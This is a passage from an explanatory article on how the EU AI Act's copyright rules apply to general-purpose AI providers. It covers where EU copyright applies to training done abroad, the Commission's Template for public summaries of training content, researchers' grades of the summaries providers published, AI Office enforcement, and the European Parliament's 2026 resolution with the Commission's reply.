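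His suggestion resembles Rosati's argument, although he raised it as a question at a hearing, not as a conclusion. Guadamuz, who also co-wrote the Google-funded study on the mining exception, objects that the book comparison misdescribes the technology. The distributor of a pirated book sells the copy itself, whereas in his view a trained model contains no copies as such. He prefers to compare the model to a person who reads a book in one country and summarises or recites it in another. The Munich court's finding that songs had been memorised counts against him where a model can reproduce a work. He also argues that a chatbot answering from a live web search may not be drawing on its training at all, and this argument does not depend on how one describes a model.

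Szpunar had taken a broad view of where EU copyright applies once before. The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement* describes his opinion in *Grand Production*, a case about the online retransmission of television broadcasts. He indicated that a member state's copyright law might apply if people in the EU could access the content, even if the original broadcast was directed at a country outside the EU. The Court never ruled because the referral was withdrawn. The case was about showing works to people in the EU, so it is more relevant to what a chatbot displays in Paris than to copying in an American data centre.

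For live retrieval, Szpunar does consider the territorial question relevant to the dispute, and he finds that the press publishers' right may govern a chatbot's use of articles without violating the principle of territoriality. A company that trains its model in America but answers European users with retrieved European news therefore cannot count on being protected because it trained the model there.

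### Voluntary commitments and the proposal to delete the recital

A company can also promise to respect EU opt-outs everywhere, which raises no territoriality problem because nobody is imposing EU law on it. Quintais found this approach in the first draft of the Code of Practice, from November 2024, and called it "voluntary extraterritoriality". The draft linked the copyright policy to a model's entire lifecycle. Signatories were to check whether a dataset's makers had respected opt-outs before contracting for it, and nothing limited the check to mining in the EU. They were also to exclude pirate sites listed by authorities in the countries where the providers were established, which could include countries outside the EU. Quintais considered this approach more promising than the recital because it relied on consent and market incentives.

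Earlier drafts of the Code had mentioned recital 106 or pointed more clearly towards commitments beyond the EU, but the third draft did neither. Quintais thought its measures could mean that signatories promise reasonable efforts wherever they or their suppliers crawl, or only where EU copyright law applies. He told MLex that it seemed prudent for the drafters to take no position, given the legal uncertainty and the difficulties the Code already faced.

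The dispute matters little for a signatory's own crawling if all its crawlers follow robots.txt, wherever they run. It matters far more for companies that have not accepted the Code's copyright chapter, such as Meta and xAI.

In June 2025, Quintais suggested to MLex that legislators could remove recital 106 in a future simplification of EU law if they found it too complicated. His report did not call for deletion, and he also mentioned that the Commission could instead clarify the recital in non-binding guidelines. Meta and Google, which would both benefit from a narrower duty, supported the Lisbon Council's research for the report. Quintais states that he worked with academic independence, and he had already made the same legal argument in 2024.

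The obvious objection to deleting the recital is that this would reward companies for training where copyright law is laxer, which the legislators wanted to prevent. Quintais doubts that the recital does much for creators, and thinks it unclear that applying EU standards abroad would raise their pay. He adds that moving abroad is also risky for developers, because open-ended exceptions such as fair use can leave them less certain of their legal position than the EU's text and data mining rules do.

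Deleting the recital might also achieve less than proponents hope. If Abbamonte is right that the duty follows from Article 2(1)(a), the duty would remain, and providers would only lose the clearest explanation of it. Legislators would have to amend Article 53 itself to be certain of exempting training outside the EU. Parliament, however, called in 2026 for EU copyright law to apply wherever training takes place.

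## What does the public summary of training content reveal, and who checks it?

A rightholder needs to know what a company trained on before they can complain that it ignored an opt-out. The training-content summary is meant to tell them, but recital 107's aim of helping rightholders enforce their rights conflicts with its aim of protecting trade secrets.

The legislators compromised on a summary that is comprehensive rather than technically detailed. A provider has to account for every kind of source it used, but not for each file. This is workable for the provider but difficult for anyone enforcing copyright, because an infringement claim is about a particular work.

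### The Template, part by part

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) gives providers a form for the summary the recital describes. It covers content used at every stage of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning. It does not require providers to disclose pages that a chatbot retrieves live to answer a question, unless the model is trained on them. A summary would therefore be of little help to a publisher with a complaint such as Like Company's about Gemini's answers.

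The form begins with general information, such as the model's name, its release date in the EU, the languages in the data and the date of the newest data. Providers give the amount of data only in broad ranges. The middle range for text, from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words), spans a factor of 10,000.

The provider then describes its sources:

| Source | What the provider must disclose |
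|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large dataset and a link to it, and a general description of the others |
| Datasets licensed from rightholders | Whether it has any, and whether they contain text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones if they are publicly known, and otherwise a general description |
| Scraped websites | The names, purposes and behaviour of its crawlers, the collection period, the types of site, and a list of the largest domains |
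| User data | Whether it trained on users' prompts or on data from its other services, and a description of those services |
| Synthetic data | The names of any models on the market that generated it, and information about other models used |
| Anything else | A narrative description |

A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the provider used. Providers may not split a dataset to get below that threshold.

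The Commission asks for very little information about licensed data because the rightholders are parties to the contracts and already know about them. That is reasonable for a newspaper that licensed its archive, but less helpful to a freelance journalist whose articles were in the archive and who never saw the contract.

In the last part of the form, providers describe how they respected opt-outs and removed illegal content. Szpunar sees the summary as a way for rightholders to check on opt-outs, but this part gives them only the provider's description of its own measures. They might learn that the provider's crawlers follow robots.txt, but not whether a crawler did so on a particular website.

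### Can a photographer find her own website?

The list of domains is the most specific part of the Template. A provider must list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it scraped from each. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

Suppose a large company and a small one each scraped 2 million domains. The large company must list 200,000 of them. The small company must list only 1,000, because its limit is 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The 5% rule only matters for small companies that scraped fewer than 20,000 domains.

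A photographer's portfolio site that gets a few dozen visitors a week could still make the list, because domains are ranked by size rather than traffic. If the site has thousands of full-resolution pictures, it could rank above a popular blog that is mostly text. With a few hundred compressed images, it would probably be among the 1.8 million domains that even the large company can leave out. But it's unclear how providers should compare images with text. The Template requires a ranking by size "in a representative manner across all modalities" without specifying a unit or a method, and MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reports uncertainty about the scope of the requirement.

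A photographer who finds her website in the summary's list of domains would learn only that the company used something from it, and not finding it there would prove nothing. If her pictures are also on a stock agency's website, the agency's domain may well be listed, but she couldn't tell from that whether the company took her photographs or someone else's.

The photographer can also search her server's logs for the provider's crawlers, which the summary should name, although a visit doesn't prove that the company trained on what it collected. Snapshots of Common Crawl, the web archive, count as public datasets, so a provider that used one doesn't have to include the websites in it in the domain list. If the summary identifies the snapshot, she can check whether it contains her site.

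The Commission recommends that providers tell rightholders, on request, whether they scraped and trained on protected content from a particular domain that is not on the summary's list. A yes would be almost as useful as a list of works to a photographer who owns her domain and took every picture on it, but far less useful to a songwriter whose lyrics are on other people's websites. Answering is voluntary, so a provider can ignore the question without breaching the Template.

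### What the AI Office checks

Recital 108 rules out a work-by-work assessment, and the Commission's notice applies that limit to the summary. The AI Office may verify that a provider has filled in the Template correctly and request corrections, but it will not check whether the provider used specific content.

The AI Office can act on a publisher's complaint that a summary has no list of domains, but it will not investigate a complaint that the company trained on one of the publisher's novels. For that, the publisher has to go to court. This division makes sense because deciding whether copying was unlawful means examining ownership, licences and exceptions under national copyright laws, which is a court's job. But the publisher then needs evidence that the company used the novel, and the summary is not designed to provide it. The notice cites Article 8 of the EU's directive on enforcing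 intellectual property rights, which lets courts order disclosure, but only after a rightholder has started infringement proceedings.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the duty to publish a summary since 2 August 2026, a year after the duty took effect. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the EU market before August 2025. They may leave out information about these older models that they cannot recover without disproportionate effort, but they must explain the gaps. A provider that keeps training a model on new data must update its summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

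The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €300 million. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict their access to the market.

The Digital Omnibus on AI did not change this timetable. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, reports that the Omnibus postponed rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, while enforcement against providers of general-purpose models began as planned. The article also describes a new complaint tool that anyone can use to report a suspected breach to the AI Office.

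### What providers have published

The largest developers were slow to comply. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty took effect, and Google followed with Gemini 3 in November 2025. In December, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found no meaningful summary for either model or for Mistral's new ones. OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions of their data. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that by January 2026 the Commission was questioning whether leading companies complied.

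That month, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for all available summaries for their paper *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). They found four, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, and nothing from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They scored the five documents on 242 points, giving more weight to those they considered important. The "transparency" score measured whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the "usefulness" score measured whether readers could easily find and understand it.

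Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft answered that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

These scores measure how well a provider filled in the form, not how much a reader learns about the data. The image company Bria AI scored 87% and 95% partly because it reported using only licensed data, for which the Template requires very little information. Outsiders cannot compare a summary with the training data, so a well-written but false summary could score highly.

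Many more summaries appeared around the start of enforcement. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the Dublin research group where Blankvoort and Pandit work, counted 39 on 7 August. Most received a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The group found that:

- no provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the Template explicitly requires a list;
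- most providers named Common Crawl but not the version they had used;
- some, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers;
- Google covered whole families of models with a single document, despite significant differences in how it had trained them;
- many summaries were very hard to find.

The first three failings are serious for the photographer because they leave her without the domain list or either of her other clues. The letter grades depend partly on the researchers' judgement about what matters, but omitting the list of domains is a plain departure from the Template.

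By early December 2026, the tracker AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them. It also listed 46 models that, on a preliminary analysis, should have a summary but don't, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A selection of the grades shows how far the large developers are behind the best small ones:

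| Provider and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
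| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |

Meta and xAI rejected the copyright chapter of the voluntary Code, but both published summaries because these are compulsory. In August the group had found only one summary from a Chinese company, MiniMax. By December, DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance had also published summaries.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents such companies in the EU. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered copyright compliance as well as safety and cybersecurity, and that Virkkunen did not name the companies. According to the AI Accountability Lab's tracker, the AI Office is also investigating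 compliance with the duty to publish a training-content summary.

### How much detail is possible?

Rightholders' groups objected in a joint statement in July 2025 that the summary is too coarse to prove that a company used a particular work. Even completing the Template perfectly would not solve this problem. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* also criticises the lack of detail. The organisation had wanted precise figures for the size and composition of datasets, and considers the broad ranges a watered-down substitute. But it credits the Commission with covering every stage of training and with adopting the categories of data that Open Future had proposed in its own template.

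The Commission replies that Article 53 requires only a "summary" and that a list of individual works would go beyond that requirement. This is a strong argument about what the Act requires now, but it doesn't show that the Act requires enough.

AI companies want to protect their trade secrets. Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) called training data one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets. xAI challenged a California law similar to the EU's in court, saying it forces the company to reveal trade secrets. According to Orr's *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026), a federal court rejected the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing.

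The strength of the trade-secret argument depends on what a company would have to reveal. How it filters and mixes its data may well give it an advantage, and the Template lets it keep the exact mix confidential. The case for keeping a crawler's name secret seems weaker, because the crawler can identify itself to every website it visits.

Companies also object to the cost. This objection to the current Template is weakened by the fact that small organisations with far fewer resources have produced the best summaries. Their job may have been easier, though, because developers that already publish their datasets have less to reconstruct or hide.

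A list of individual works would be much harder to produce. In a June 2026 post on Techdirt's *ai training* page, Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, argues against a California bill that would require one. He writes that the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of protected works, and that copyright information online is often incomplete or impossible to verify. The problem would be worse in the EU, where authors don't need to register their works.

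But this is mainly an objection to making providers decide which works are protected and who owns them. A provider could instead publish the addresses of all the pages and files it used, as LAION does with its image links, and let rightholders search for their own. That would avoid the ownership problem but strengthen the trade-secret objection, because it would reveal much more about how the company selects its data.

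Orr doubts that more detail would be enough. Even a complete list of the training data would not explain why a company chose those sources, how its crawlers decide which pages to collect, or how anyone can contest these choices. His point matters most to people studying bias, but a photographer who wants to know whether a company used her pictures would gain a great deal from the list alone.

### Parliament's demands and the Commission's reply

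On 10 March 2026, the European Parliament voted by 460 to 71, with 88 abstentions, for much stronger rules. Its resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), is not binding, but it calls on the Commission to propose legislation. The best-known demand, an itemised list of every protected work used for training, appears only in a recital of the resolution, not in an operative paragraph.

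The operative paragraphs are less specific. Paragraph 12 calls for transparency and source documentation, involving a trusted intermediary such as the EU's intellectual property office, and recommends further work on the Template. It also calls on AI companies to keep detailed records of their crawling for live retrieval. Under paragraph 16, EU copyright law would apply wherever training takes place, and models that don't comply could not enter the EU market.

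Paragraph 24 could change lawsuits most. It calls for a rebuttable presumption that a provider used protected works when the provider has not fully met the resolution's transparency obligations. At present, the photographer generally has to prove that a company used her pictures. Under the presumption, the company would have to show that it didn't. If she won, the company would also pay her reasonable legal costs. The company could still argue that its use was lawful because it had a licence or the mining exception applied.

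The presumption would put the burden of proof on the party that has the data and can search it. It would also give companies a reason to publish better summaries, even if the AI Office never fined anyone. But proving that a work is absent from trillions of tokens is difficult, especially if the data contains excerpts or altered copies. Biga, in his Meta-funded policy brief, counts such a presumption among the major barriers to data access and sees its absence as an advantage of the current opt-out system. The presumption's reach would depend on how strict the transparency obligations were, since almost every provider would face it if a single missing work were enough to trigger it.

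The European Commission replied later that spring in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright*. The section on transparency responds to paragraphs 12, 14 and 24 but does not mention the presumption. In it, the Commission defends the Template as a clear and uniform framework, repeats the recommendation that providers answer rightholders' requests, and promises to review the Template if necessary. The Commission will also "explore the need for complementary mechanisms" to help rightholders get the information they need for licensing and enforcement.

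According to the reply, summaries should also give rightholders the list of the top 10% of scraped domains. When the AI Accountability Lab reported its findings in August, no provider had published such a list.
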